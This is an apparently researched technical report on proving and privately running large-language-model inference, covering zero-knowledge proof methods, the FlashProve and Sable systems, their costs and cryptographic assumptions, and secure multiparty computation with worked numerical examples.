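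Wrapping can hide false values here too. If a prover used the false remainder 5 exactly 101 times, the fractions would add up to 101/(Z − 5), which is zero modulo 101, so the false remainders would not affect the equation. Long texts can need more lookups than a 31-bit field has elements, so Solberg divides the lookups into batches that are each smaller than the prime.

In attention, the part of a layer that relates each token to the earlier ones, the model gives each pair of tokens a score and applies softmax to each token's scores. The integer version of softmax finds the largest of these scores, M, subtracts each score from M, and looks up the exponential of minus the difference in a table. A dishonest prover might use the wrong M. If M is too small, at least one difference is negative, and the field represents it as a huge number that isn't in the table, so the lookup fails. If M is too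 large, the prover fails a separate check that M is one of the actual scores.

Non-linear steps are a small share of a model's arithmetic but the most computationally demanding part of a proof. In a matrix product, thousands of multiplications merge into one sum, and the prover never has to commit to the individual products. Lookups don't merge this way, so the prover has to commit to each value that comes out of the table and show that it belongs there. Even a matrix product ends in a rounding step that needs about two lookups for every output. Attention is the most demanding step for long texts, because the number of scores grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Each attention head (one of several copies of attention that run side by side in a layer) has about 500,000 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for a text of 10,000.

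### Proving only the experts that ran

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. The other 120 do no arithmetic for that token, so there are no products, roundings or activations from them to prove. The prover's work can therefore scale with the roughly three billion parameters active for each token rather than all 30 billion. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a prototype for models of this type.

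The router's choice needs its own proof, because otherwise a dishonest prover could send tokens to whichever experts gave the answer it wanted. In Solberg's system, the prover commits to a threshold score and to a yes or no for every expert. It then proves that exactly eight experts are marked yes, that none of them scored below the threshold, and that no other expert scored above it, with a fixed rule for ties. A further sumcheck checks that each expert's computation uses the weights stored under that expert's number.

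Part of the prover's work stays the same however few experts a token uses, because the commitment covers every expert and the prover has to open it for each proof. A longer text spreads that work over more tokens.

### Binding the weights with a polynomial commitment

In the sumcheck example, the verifier needed the value of w(7) but didn't know w. If the prover could just state the value, it could choose one that would make the last check pass. The prover who claimed 23 and sent h needs w(7)·(−10) to equal 85, so it would say that w(7) is 42.

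A polynomial commitment rules this out. It is a short value that fixes an entire polynomial and lets the prover show later what the polynomial equals at one point without handing over the rest. A prover who has committed to w(X) = 3 + 2X can show that w(7) = 17 but cannot show that w(7) = 42.

Solberg builds the commitment from hashes. The prover evaluates the polynomial at more points than are needed to define it and computes a Merkle root of the results. Two points define the line 3 + 2X, but the prover might evaluate it at four, which gives the list 3, 5, 7, 9. This redundancy, called a Reed–Solomon code, spreads any change across the list. The weights (3, 6) would give 3, 6, 9, 12, which differs in three places out of four, so someone who checks a few random places will probably notice the change.

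To show a value, the prover folds the list. It uses a random number from the verifier to merge the entries in pairs, which halves the list, and repeats this until the list is short enough to send. The verifier then opens random entries in the earlier lists and checks that they were folded correctly. If each check has a 3/4 chance of missing a cheat, the probability that 150 independent checks all miss it is about 2 in 10¹⁹.

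The developer commits to the weights once and uses the same commitment for every proof. The trace is different for each proof, so the prover commits each time to the trace's values and the counts for the lookup tables, before it learns any of the random numbers used to test them.

Wang divides the proof by layer instead. Each layer gets its own short proofs, and the commitment to one layer's output has to match the commitment to the next layer's input. This lets separate machines prove separate layers at the same time. A Merkle root of all the weights goes into every layer's proof, so a prover can't combine layers from different models.

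### Hiding the weights

The example as it stands is not zero-knowledge. The verifier sees that g(0) = 12 and knows that the first input is 4, so it can work out that the first weight is 3.

The prover can hide g by adding noise to it. Before the sumcheck, it commits to a random polynomial, say m(X) = 50 + 9X + 20X², and states that m(0) + m(1) = 28 modulo 101. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 5, and the two run the sumcheck on

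g(X) + 5m(X) = 60 + 47X + 96X²

The values at 0 and 1 add up to 61, which matches the required total of 22 + 5·28 modulo 101. A false output would still make the two totals differ, but the coefficients no longer reveal the weights.

The last step would still reveal that w(7) = 17, and anyone who also knows the output, 22, could then solve for both weights. So the prover also adds a random multiple of X(X − 1) to w before committing to it. This term is zero at 0 and 1, where the weights are, and makes the value at any other point random. It also raises the degree of the sumcheck polynomials, including the noise, from 2 to 3, which slightly increases the chance of missing a cheat.

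### Removing the conversation

Up to this point the verifier has had to be present to send random numbers. The transcript would not convince anyone else, because the two parties could have agreed on the numbers beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. After computing g, the prover sets

r = H(statement, commitment to the weights, g)

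where the statement includes the prompt and the output, and carries on as if a verifier had picked r. Whoever checks the proof later recomputes the hash. A prover who changes g gets a new and unpredictable r, so it can't fit one to the other.

A cheating prover can, however, retry in private as often as it likes. With a 2/101 chance per attempt, it would need about 50 attempts in the small example, which a laptop can make in a fraction of a second. Real systems therefore need error probabilities much smaller than a live exchange would require. Solberg bounds a cheating prover's chance of success at roughly Q·ε, where Q is the number of hashes it can compute and ε is the largest error of any single step. If ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a prover that computes 2⁶⁰ hashes has about one chance in a trillion of succeeding.

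The hash must also cover everything the random number tests. If r depended only on the prompt, the prover would know r before choosing h and could choose an h that agrees with g at r. For the same reason, the Z that tests the lookups must come from a hash that includes the commitments to the trace and the counts.

The result is a file that anyone can check later. If the file is short and hides the weights, it is a zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). Cryptographers call a proof an "argument" when it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes zkSNARKs as uniquely suited to proving inference.

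### What a valid proof means

If a verifier has the input (4, 2), the output 22, the published commitment and a proof that passes, they can conclude that the committed weights turn this input into 22 under the agreed integer procedure. This is enough to expose a host that used a cheaper model. Anthropic also considers routing services that secretly substitute another model and attackers who alter the tokens on their way to the user.

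*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) defines the claim being proved as possession of a valid trace of the computation, whichever GPU produced it. The provider could therefore have run the model a second time, a week later, just to make the proof. Song points out that this would save the provider nothing, because producing a valid trace afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest inference.

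A provider that proves every answer may therefore still be doing undeclared work on the same GPUs. It can also choose which requests to answer. Solberg notes that when the sampling seed depends on a random number from the user, a server could refuse requests until it receives a number that leads to an answer the provider prefers. Users would have to count the refusals to detect this.

The proof shows that the committed weights produced the output, not that the output is true. If the weights produce the sentence "Paris is in Italy", there is a valid proof that they do. The proof also doesn't show that the model is safe. A back door is part of the model's weights, so a model with one can still produce outputs with valid proofs. Even if an auditor has tested the committed weights, the assurance of safety is only as good as the tests.

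The user also has to know what prompt the proof refers to. Providers often put hidden instructions in front of the user's text, and these change the answer. In Solberg's system, the user must receive the full prompt, and the proof fails if the beginning is hidden. Song has the provider commit to the hidden instructions along with the weights, so they stay secret but the provider can't swap them without changing the commitment.

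Song's main criticism of complete proofs is that they cover an integer version of the model, while providers serve a floating-point one. In long texts, or when two tokens have nearly equal scores, the two versions can pick different tokens, and then an honest provider has no valid proof for the answer it sent. The failure to produce a proof can also leak information, because it depends on values inside the model that should stay secret. Song proposes leaving the serving software unchanged and checking a random sample of its floating-point steps against limits on rounding error. This proves a weaker claim, because some bad computation can pass as long as its share stays below a threshold.

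The criticism is fair for any system that a provider adds to its existing floating-point service. It is much weaker if the provider serves the integer model to users, as Solberg intends, because the proof is then about the model they get. The provider should then tell users how much accuracy the model loses in the conversion to integers.

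## What proofs of large-model inference cost and what they assume

The provider needs GPU time to generate a proof, and the user has to download it and spend some time checking it on an ordinary processor. Proof systems differ widely in GPU time, download size and checking time. They also differ in how much of a reply they prove, so a system sometimes needs fewer resources just because it proves less.

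### From zkLLM to early 2026

Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM in 2024. On one NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU, it proved a pass of 2,048 tokens through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Committing to the weights, which is done once per model, took another 986 seconds. This was a large advance at the time, but a GPU normally finishes the same computation without a proof in about a second.

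Gailly and colleagues note that zkLLM concentrates on parts of the computation, such as softmax. Their system, DeepProve, covers every token of a reply. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

Wang's NanoZK produces much smaller proofs, about 83 kilobytes in total for a 12-layer model. Its speed on a real model is less certain, because Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token. The test machine ran out of memory at 256, and the smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768. Wang projects that a GPU would need about 68 seconds per layer at that width, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence.

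In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that a check based on secure multiparty computation was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof on one pass through Llama-2-7B, though with weaker guarantees. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million of funding that August and declared the problem of practical proofs solved, though it labelled its own speed figures as alpha results.

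### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it in November 2026. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec reports about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores.

The model is far too big for one GPU, so FlashProve keeps the weights in about 290 gigabytes of the server's main memory and moves them through the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time. Proving several requests together spreads the time spent moving weights across the batch. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 17 tokens per second for a single request and 111 across a batch of 24. A full-length request therefore takes about a minute to prove alone and nearly four minutes in a batch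 of 24.

These speeds count the tokens that the prover processes, but it certifies far fewer. Solberg explains that each FlashProve proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and, by default, checks only the token after the window. A batch of 24 proofs therefore certifies 24 tokens in about 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. Checking each token of a 300-token answer this way would take 300 proofs and about 46 minutes of GPU time.

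A proof of one token is fairly weak evidence about the rest of the reply. Suppose a host secretly generates its replies with a cheaper model that agrees with the advertised one on nine tokens out of ten. If a user picks one position at random and asks for a proof of that token, the host can run the advertised model afterwards and produce a valid proof nine times out of ten. The user would need to check many positions to be confident of catching the substitution.

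FlashProve also has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply, but it doesn't require each token to have the highest score, so a dishonest host still has some choice of words. Neither policy checks random sampling or detects whether the host cut a reply short.

The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Users download the 6.5-megabyte commitment once and an 18.78-megabyte proof for each request. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop should manage it, though few people would want to do it for every message.

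### Sable

Solberg's Sable, also from November 2026, uses one proof for a whole reply, covering every generated token, the stopping rule and, at temperatures above 0, the random sampling. Sampling adds almost no overhead.

Solberg tested it on one RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, a proof of one 4,096-token text took 92.5 seconds. Proving four such texts together took 253 seconds, less than four times as long, because they share the work on the weights. A single text of 16,384 tokens, the same total length, took 398 seconds because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. Longer texts hit a memory limit, and a test with 32,000 tokens failed.

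At $2.50 per hour for the GPU, the 92.5-second proof costs 6.4 cents. Running the same request on Solberg's own serving engine costs a little over a tenth of a cent.

Sable saves much less proving time on a mixture-of-experts model than the drop in parameters used per token would suggest. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-32B, but its proof still took 84.7 seconds. Running fewer experts doesn't reduce the work of proving attention or committing to all 30 billion weights.

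| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active) | Qwen2.5-32B (all active) |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time | About 223 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for one text of 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time, one thread or core | 21 s | 19 s |
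| What one proof checks | One token by default | The whole reply |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The last row matters most to a company with a closed model. Every Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, so a company that used Sable for long enough would reveal them in full.

Solberg plans to shrink the proofs and hide the weights by recursion, in which a second proof shows that the first one passes verification. The hashing part of this second proof exists and would add about 5.5 seconds to the 92.5, but the rest of its arithmetic and the zero-knowledge layers do not exist yet. Hiding the weights might add little proving time. In Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct describes VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs of the same general type as Sable's and slows the prover by about 3%.

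### Why the overhead ratios don't compare

FlashProve's published overhead is about 72 times ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load its developers tested. Sable's is 41 to 50 times a different baseline, so the ratios alone don't show which system has the lower overhead.

FlashProve's baseline is vLLM running the same model on eight H100s in an 8-bit format. Song describes this baseline as prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text. Reading is much faster than writing because a model can read all the tokens of a text at once but has to write new ones in sequence. FlashProve's speed of 111 tokens per second and its 72-fold overhead imply a baseline of about 8,000 tokens per second for each GPU.

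Solberg instead calculates Sable's overhead relative to its own engine for the integer model, which took 1.86 seconds to process the prompt and generate 16 tokens. SGLang, using an 8-bit format, took about 1.06 seconds for the same request. Relative to SGLang, Sable's overhead is a factor of about 90.

A slow baseline can make the overhead look low. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overhead is a factor of 17 because Solberg's engine takes 201 milliseconds to write each token with that model. It rises to 41 when the baseline includes only reading.

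The overhead also depends on how many of the 4,096 tokens the model writes rather than reads. A proof takes about the same time either way. If the model wrote 512 tokens instead of 16, Solberg's engine would need about 20 seconds to produce them at 37 milliseconds each, and the overhead would fall below 5. That figure would understate the overhead on a busy server, which writes for many users at once and spends much less GPU time on each.

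A better comparison divides the proving time by the number of tokens and of active parameters. Solberg calculates 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve, and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Proving time by this measure fell about fiftyfold in two years, partly because of newer GPUs. The measure favours FlashProve, which was tested on short texts, where attention takes little computation. Still, FlashProve and Sable are close, and FlashProve also hides the weights.

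### What the integer model loses

Both systems prove inference on an integer version of the model, which is slightly worse than the original. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the normal 16-bit version on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The two versions produced the same next token at 86.3% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity was 8.3% higher. About a third of the gap came from rounding queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares, to 8 bits.

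On the newer Qwen3 models, Solberg narrowed the gap by choosing better scales for the queries and keys, which adds no work to the proof. This removed 53% of the extra perplexity for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B. Both integer models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The scores may have changed so little because a different token often expresses the same meaning.

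FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit Llama at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Sable's rate was 13.7%, but it was measured on a different model and different texts. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmark, so the effect on its answers is harder to judge. They started from a version of Llama that someone else had already compressed to 4 bits, which may account for some of the differences from the 16-bit model.

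Even a few per cent disagreement is a lot for a provider that serves the normal model and proves the integer one. If the two versions disagreed independently on 6.8% of tokens, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. The real share is probably higher, because a model's own writing is more predictable than Wikipedia.

Sable also has a gap on some inputs, where the prover has to stop because an intermediate value exceeds the integer model's allowed range. If the weights are open, users can run the integer model themselves to check whether this caused a refusal.

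### Hashes, elliptic curves and quantum computers

The proofs assume that certain problems are too hard for anyone to solve. FlashProve relies on the hash function BLAKE2 and Sable on BLAKE3. If a prover could find two sets of data with the same hash, it could commit to one and later open the other. Both systems also replace the verifier's random numbers with hashes, and assume that these are as unpredictable as real random numbers. Cryptographers call a hash function with this ideal behavior a random oracle.

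zkLLM and NanoZK rely on elliptic curves. The points on such a curve can be added together, and adding a point G to itself k times gives another point, kG. On a well-chosen curve, nobody knows a fast way to work out k from G and kG. This is the discrete logarithm problem.

A simple curve-based commitment to the weights (3, 5) is the point 3G + 5H, where G and H are public points. Suppose H is 7G, which nobody is supposed to know. The commitment is then 3G + 35G = 38G. A prover who discovers the 7 can look for other weights (a, b) with a + 7b = 38, such as (10, 4). These weights have the same commitment, but for the input (4, 2) they give an output of 48 instead of 22.

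The curve that zkLLM uses also has a pairing, an operation that lets a verifier check products of hidden numbers. Pairings allow very short proofs, but many systems that use them need a trusted setup, in which someone generates a secret number and publishes values computed from it. That person then has to delete the secret, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. NanoZK uses a curve without pairings and needs no such setup.

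A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem quickly, which would let provers cheat in both zkLLM and NanoZK. Wang acknowledges this weakness in NanoZK. Known quantum attacks on hash functions are much weaker, and a longer hash can compensate for them. Razzaq reports that Anthropic describes FlashProve as secure against quantum computers for this reason. Hash-based proofs are larger, however, because the prover has to send many opened entries with the hashes that link them to the commitment.

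Someone with a quantum computer in 2040 could forge a proof and backdate it to 2026, so anyone who keeps proofs as long-term records also needs reliable evidence of when each one arrived. A check actually made in 2026 would still be reliable.

Hash-based systems also depend on how their designers count the ways to cheat. Solberg puts the chance of getting past any single step of Sable at no more than about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt. For the weakest step, that figure includes the effect of a proof of work. The actual chance is about 2⁻⁷³, but the prover must solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes before each attempt, so repeated cheating takes more computation. Solberg also admits that one step of the analysis combines published theorems in a way that no single theorem covers, although that step has a wide safety margin.

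### Attacks on Fiat–Shamir and errors in code

Programmers often get the Fiat–Shamir transform wrong by leaving data out of the hash. *Weak Fiat–Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports this mistake in 36 open-source implementations, affecting 12 proof systems, and describes new attacks on four of those systems. Once someone notices the mistake, the programmer only has to add the missing data.

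*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard proof system that works backwards through a computation with sumchecks, as Sable does. For any particular hash function, it shows how to design a program for which a prover can produce a valid proof of a false output. The program computes the hash as one of its steps, so it can predict the "random" number meant to catch cheating. No such attack would work against a true random oracle, so a security proof in that ideal setting doesn't guarantee that the real system is safe.

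The attack requires the prover to choose the program. In Sable the program is a fixed, public procedure of matrix products and table lookups, so the published attack doesn't carry over directly. But a dishonest developer does choose the weights. Hiding the trick in them seems far-fetched, but present evidence doesn't rule it out.

Sable's soundness theorem also assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, because larger weights could make the sums wrap around. Anyone can check this for an open model, but a closed model would need an extra proof, which Solberg has not built. Users also need a trustworthy copy of the hash that fixes the lookup tables and other constants. If the server supplies that hash, it can choose its own tables and prove a different computation.

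### What FlashProve's machine-checked proofs cover

FlashProve's developers tried to reduce the risk of such errors with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They used it to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. According to 杨's *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, Lean files make up about 95% of the released code, and Claude did much of the writing and checking.

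The release contains a slow verifier written in Lean, which provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and a faster one written in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will. A user who doubts an important result can run the Lean verifier as well.

Pogorelec reports that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express what users care about, because Lean checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions. If a definition of "valid output" left out the stopping rule, Lean would still accept the proof. Anthropic provides an interactive tool to help people read the statements.

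The prover has not been formally verified, so people have to audit it. An error in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could make honest proofs fail or leak the weights by generating the hiding noise badly. The formal work therefore gives more assurance to users than to the company whose weights could leak.

Dalal, one of FlashProve's developers, had Claude write Lean proofs of VEIL's main theorems, which rest on thirty pages of new arguments. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough review by other cryptographers. That seems right, because reviewers also ask whether the assumptions are reasonable.

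### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Each company had been testing models it has not released when its researchers discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Fixing software will not remove these weaknesses, because the mathematics itself is at fault. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They name no algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

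The US government had already issued warnings on 2 December. According to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint notice, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

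The most useful clue is that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic explains that these standards rely on different mathematics from the affected cryptography. This suggests the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods that the standards are meant to replace. Elliptic curves are one of those methods, but The Rupture Brief notes the companies have not said whether curves are affected.

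The announcement is mildly reassuring for FlashProve and Sable, because one of NIST's post-quantum signature schemes is built entirely from hash functions and a general break of hashing would probably have affected it. But that scheme doesn't use BLAKE2 or BLAKE3, and unlike the two proof systems, its security doesn't depend on how hard it is to find two inputs with the same hash. So the announcement doesn't show that either system is safe.

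If the weaknesses extend to the curves behind zkLLM or NanoZK, a prover might be able to switch weights after committing to them, as in the example with (10, 4). Users of those systems can't tell from the announcement whether this is possible.

Attestation would have a more urgent problem, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all use elliptic-curve signatures for it. Anyone who could calculate a maker's secret root key from the public one could certify fake chips. Changing the signature method is also harder in a chip than in a proof system, because some of the keys and the code that uses them are built into the hardware.

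If the weaknesses affect how two computers agree on a key for an encrypted connection, an eavesdropper who recorded a developer sending weights to an enclave could decrypt the recording later. Switching to a new standard afterwards would not protect that recording.

The random-looking pieces used in secure multiparty computation do not depend on this mathematics. One piece alone reveals nothing about the weights, however much computing power its holder has. But the parties usually send their pieces over ordinary encrypted connections, and some protocols use public-key methods in other steps. An eavesdropper who could decrypt enough of the connections might collect enough pieces to reconstruct the weights, even if no parties colluded.

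*Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, published in July. One is on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other improves on earlier attacks against a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Neither breaks FlashProve or Sable, but the attack on HAWK shows that resistance to quantum computers doesn't guarantee resistance to new mathematical attacks. A proof system meant to last should have a hash function and commitment scheme that are easy to replace.

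## Secure multiparty computation: several parties run the model on secret shares

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the verifier, but the prover still holds them in full and reads every prompt. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties run a model together without any of them seeing the weights or the prompt. MPC mainly provides confidentiality. Ensuring integrity requires extra checks, which most MPC systems for language models omit.

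### Splitting a number into shares

Suppose a developer wants Company A and Company B to run the small model with weights (3, 5) but trusts neither with the weights. The developer picks a random number from 0 to 255, say 200, and sends it to Company A. Company B gets 3 − 200, which is 59 modulo 256. These two numbers are secret shares of the weight, and they add up to 259, which is 3 modulo 256. Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, so neither company learns anything about the weight from its own share. The developer splits the second weight the same way, into 17 and 244. Real systems often work modulo 2⁶⁴, because ordinary processors do that arithmetic automatically.

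If the input (4, 2) is public, each company can run the model on its own shares:

Company A: 4·200 + 2·17 = 834, which is 66 modulo 256

Company B: 4·59 + 2·244 = 724, which is 212 modulo 256

The user adds 66 and 212 and gets 278, which is 22 modulo 256. The companies didn't have to exchange any messages. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* that additions and multiplications by public numbers need no such communication. The same is true when the input is secret and the weights are public, and several of the fastest systems use this by hiding only the prompt.

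### Multiplying two secrets

If the weights and the input are both secret, the companies can no longer work separately. The product of a weight and an input value includes terms that multiply Company A's share of one by Company B's share of the other, and neither company has both shares.

The standard solution is a Beaver triple, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, such as a = 7, b = 9 and c = 63. Someone prepares the triple in advance and splits each number into shares, so neither company knows a, b or c.

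To multiply the weight 3 by the input 4, the companies first open two differences, which means that they exchange their shares of them and add these up. The differences are d = 3 − 7 = −4 and e = 4 − 9 = −5. Since the weight is a + d and the input is b + e, their product is

(a + d)(b + e) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 63 − 36 − 35 + 20 = 12

Both companies now know d and e, so every term is either public or a public number times a secret-shared one, and each company can compute its part alone. If the shares of a are 100 and 163, those of b are 30 and 235, and those of c are 50 and 13, Company A, which also adds the 20, gets 218, and Company B gets 50. These add up to 268, which is 12 modulo 256.

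The opened −4 doesn't reveal the weight, because a weight of 10 with a = 14 would have given the same number. But the companies can safely use each triple for only one multiplication. If they used a = 7 again for the weight 5, they would open −2, and comparing it with −4 would show that the second weight is 2 more than the first.

*LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) describes how the method also works on whole matrices. The companies mask the two matrices with random matrices and exchange a single round of messages, however large the matrices are. Each server then does about three times as many multiplications as in an ordinary run.

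The companies must scale fractions up to whole numbers, as in a zero-knowledge proof. Pentyala and colleagues scale by 2¹⁶, so the product of two scaled values is 2¹⁶ times too large and the companies must divide it by 2¹⁶, a step called truncation. The truncation method in the paper needs no messages between the companies, but its result can be off by one in the last binary digit and, with a small probability, by much more. A verifier who reruns the model on the plain weights may therefore not get an exact match.

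### Who makes the triples

The fastest systems usually rely on a dealer, a separate party that generates the triples before any prompt arrives. The dealer never sees the weights or the prompt, but the companies' customers have to trust it to compute the triples correctly and not to collude with either company. If it made a mistake and set c = 64, the product of 3 and 4 would come out as 13. If it colluded with Company A and learned that the opened number was −4, it could add a = 7 and work out that the weight is 3.

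The companies can generate the triples themselves, without a dealer, by running another protocol. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the main options. One is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Another is oblivious transfer, in which one party picks one of the other's messages without revealing which. Newer methods expand short random seeds into many triples, which saves communication but takes a lot of computation. Xue and colleagues instead put the dealer inside a protected hardware module in each server, which is much faster but again requires trusting a chip.

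### One transformer layer on shares

A layer of a language model begins by multiplying the tokens' vectors by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values. The companies can do this without exchanging messages if the weights are public; otherwise they use triples. They then multiply the queries by the keys to get the attention scores, which always requires triples because the queries and keys both depend on the secret prompt.

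For the softmax, the companies then have to find each token's largest score, calculate the exponentials and divide without seeing the numbers. Another matrix product combines the results with the values. The rest of the layer consists of normalization and two more matrix products, with an activation function such as GELU between them.

The non-linear steps are the hard ones, as in a zero-knowledge proof, but for a different reason. They depend on comparisons, and neither company can tell from its own share whether a number is positive. Modulo 256, the numbers from 128 to 255 stand for negative ones, so −3 is 253. Company A's share of the weight 3 is 200 and Company B's is 59. If the weight were −3, Company A could still hold 200, and Company B would then hold 53. The sign depends on how digits carry in the sum of the two shares.

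The classic method for comparing secret-shared numbers splits the shares into binary digits and works out the carries one at a time. In its simplest form, it takes about 64 rounds of messages for a 64-bit number. Tang and colleagues measured a delay of almost 35 milliseconds between servers in Southern California and Seattle, so 64 rounds would take more than two seconds. The companies can do thousands of comparisons in the same rounds, but they cannot start the next step until those comparisons finish. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes seven sets of comparisons, one after another.

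Pentyala and colleagues estimate the total time as

T ≈ T_comp + R·τ + S/BW

where T_comp is the time spent computing, R is the number of rounds, τ is the delay per round, S is the amount of data sent and BW is the speed of the link. A faster GPU reduces only the first term.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) breaks down the running time of SIGMA, a 2024 system, on the small language model BERT-base with 128 tokens. Softmax, GELU, normalization and truncation took 56% of the 1.6 seconds, a large share for steps that involve so little arithmetic. But when the weights are secret too, matrix products take 36 to 51% of the running time and 67 to 86% of the energy in Tang and colleagues' tests. Speeding up the non-linear steps alone would therefore not make MPC efficient.

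A designer who can choose the model can avoid much of this overhead. Pentyala and colleagues built a model with about 800,000 parameters that predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein. It doesn't apply attention to the secret drug and needs only 12,624 comparisons per prediction. It won a 2026 competition, averaging under 10 milliseconds per prediction in large batches, although the competition didn't count the dealer's work.

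Changing the model is less attractive for verification, because a claim about the changed model may not hold for the original. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and classed only seven as running the model exactly. Forty use approximations and 14 modify the model. In Ma and colleagues' tests of approximations on BERT and GPT models, accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary version.

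### Function secret sharing

The fastest GPU systems make comparisons with function secret sharing, which Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai introduced in 2015. A dealer splits a function, instead of a number, into two keys, neither of which reveals the function on its own. Each company applies its key to the same public input, and the two results are shares of the function's value.

The companies want to find the sign of a secret number x without revealing x, so they mask it first. The dealer picks a random mask, say r = 100, and gives each company a share of it. The companies add these shares to their shares of x and open the total, x + r, modulo 256. For x = 3 they see 103. For x = −3, which is stored as 253, the sum is 353, so they see 97. Without knowing r, they can't tell from the total whether x is negative.

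The sign of x is its highest binary digit, which is 1 for a negative number. It follows from the opened number by the ordinary rule for subtraction:

top(x) = top(x + r) ⊕ top(r) ⊕ [low(x + r) < low(r)]

Here top means the highest binary digit and low means the number formed by the remaining digits. The bracket is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if not, and ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two sides is 1. The numbers 103, 97 and 100 all have a top digit of 0, so the sign of x depends only on the bracket. Since 103 is not below 100, x = 3 is positive, and since 97 is below 100, x = −3 is negative.

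The companies therefore need to know whether the opened number is below r without learning r. The dealer could write out the answer for every number from 0 to 127 and split each answer into shares. Each company would then look up its share in its own table. With 64-bit numbers the tables would need 2⁶³ entries, so real systems generate the entries from a binary tree of pseudorandom numbers. Each company's key has about 16 bytes for each of the tree's 63 levels, or roughly a kilobyte in total. To compute an entry, a company follows one path down the tree, doing some encryption at each level, without sending any messages.

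A GPU can follow thousands of these paths at once. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, takes three rounds of messages this way. Ma and colleagues handle smoother functions such as GELU by dividing the input range into intervals and using a simple polynomial on each. One set of keys finds the interval and another looks up the polynomial's coefficients, so neither company learns which interval contains the input.

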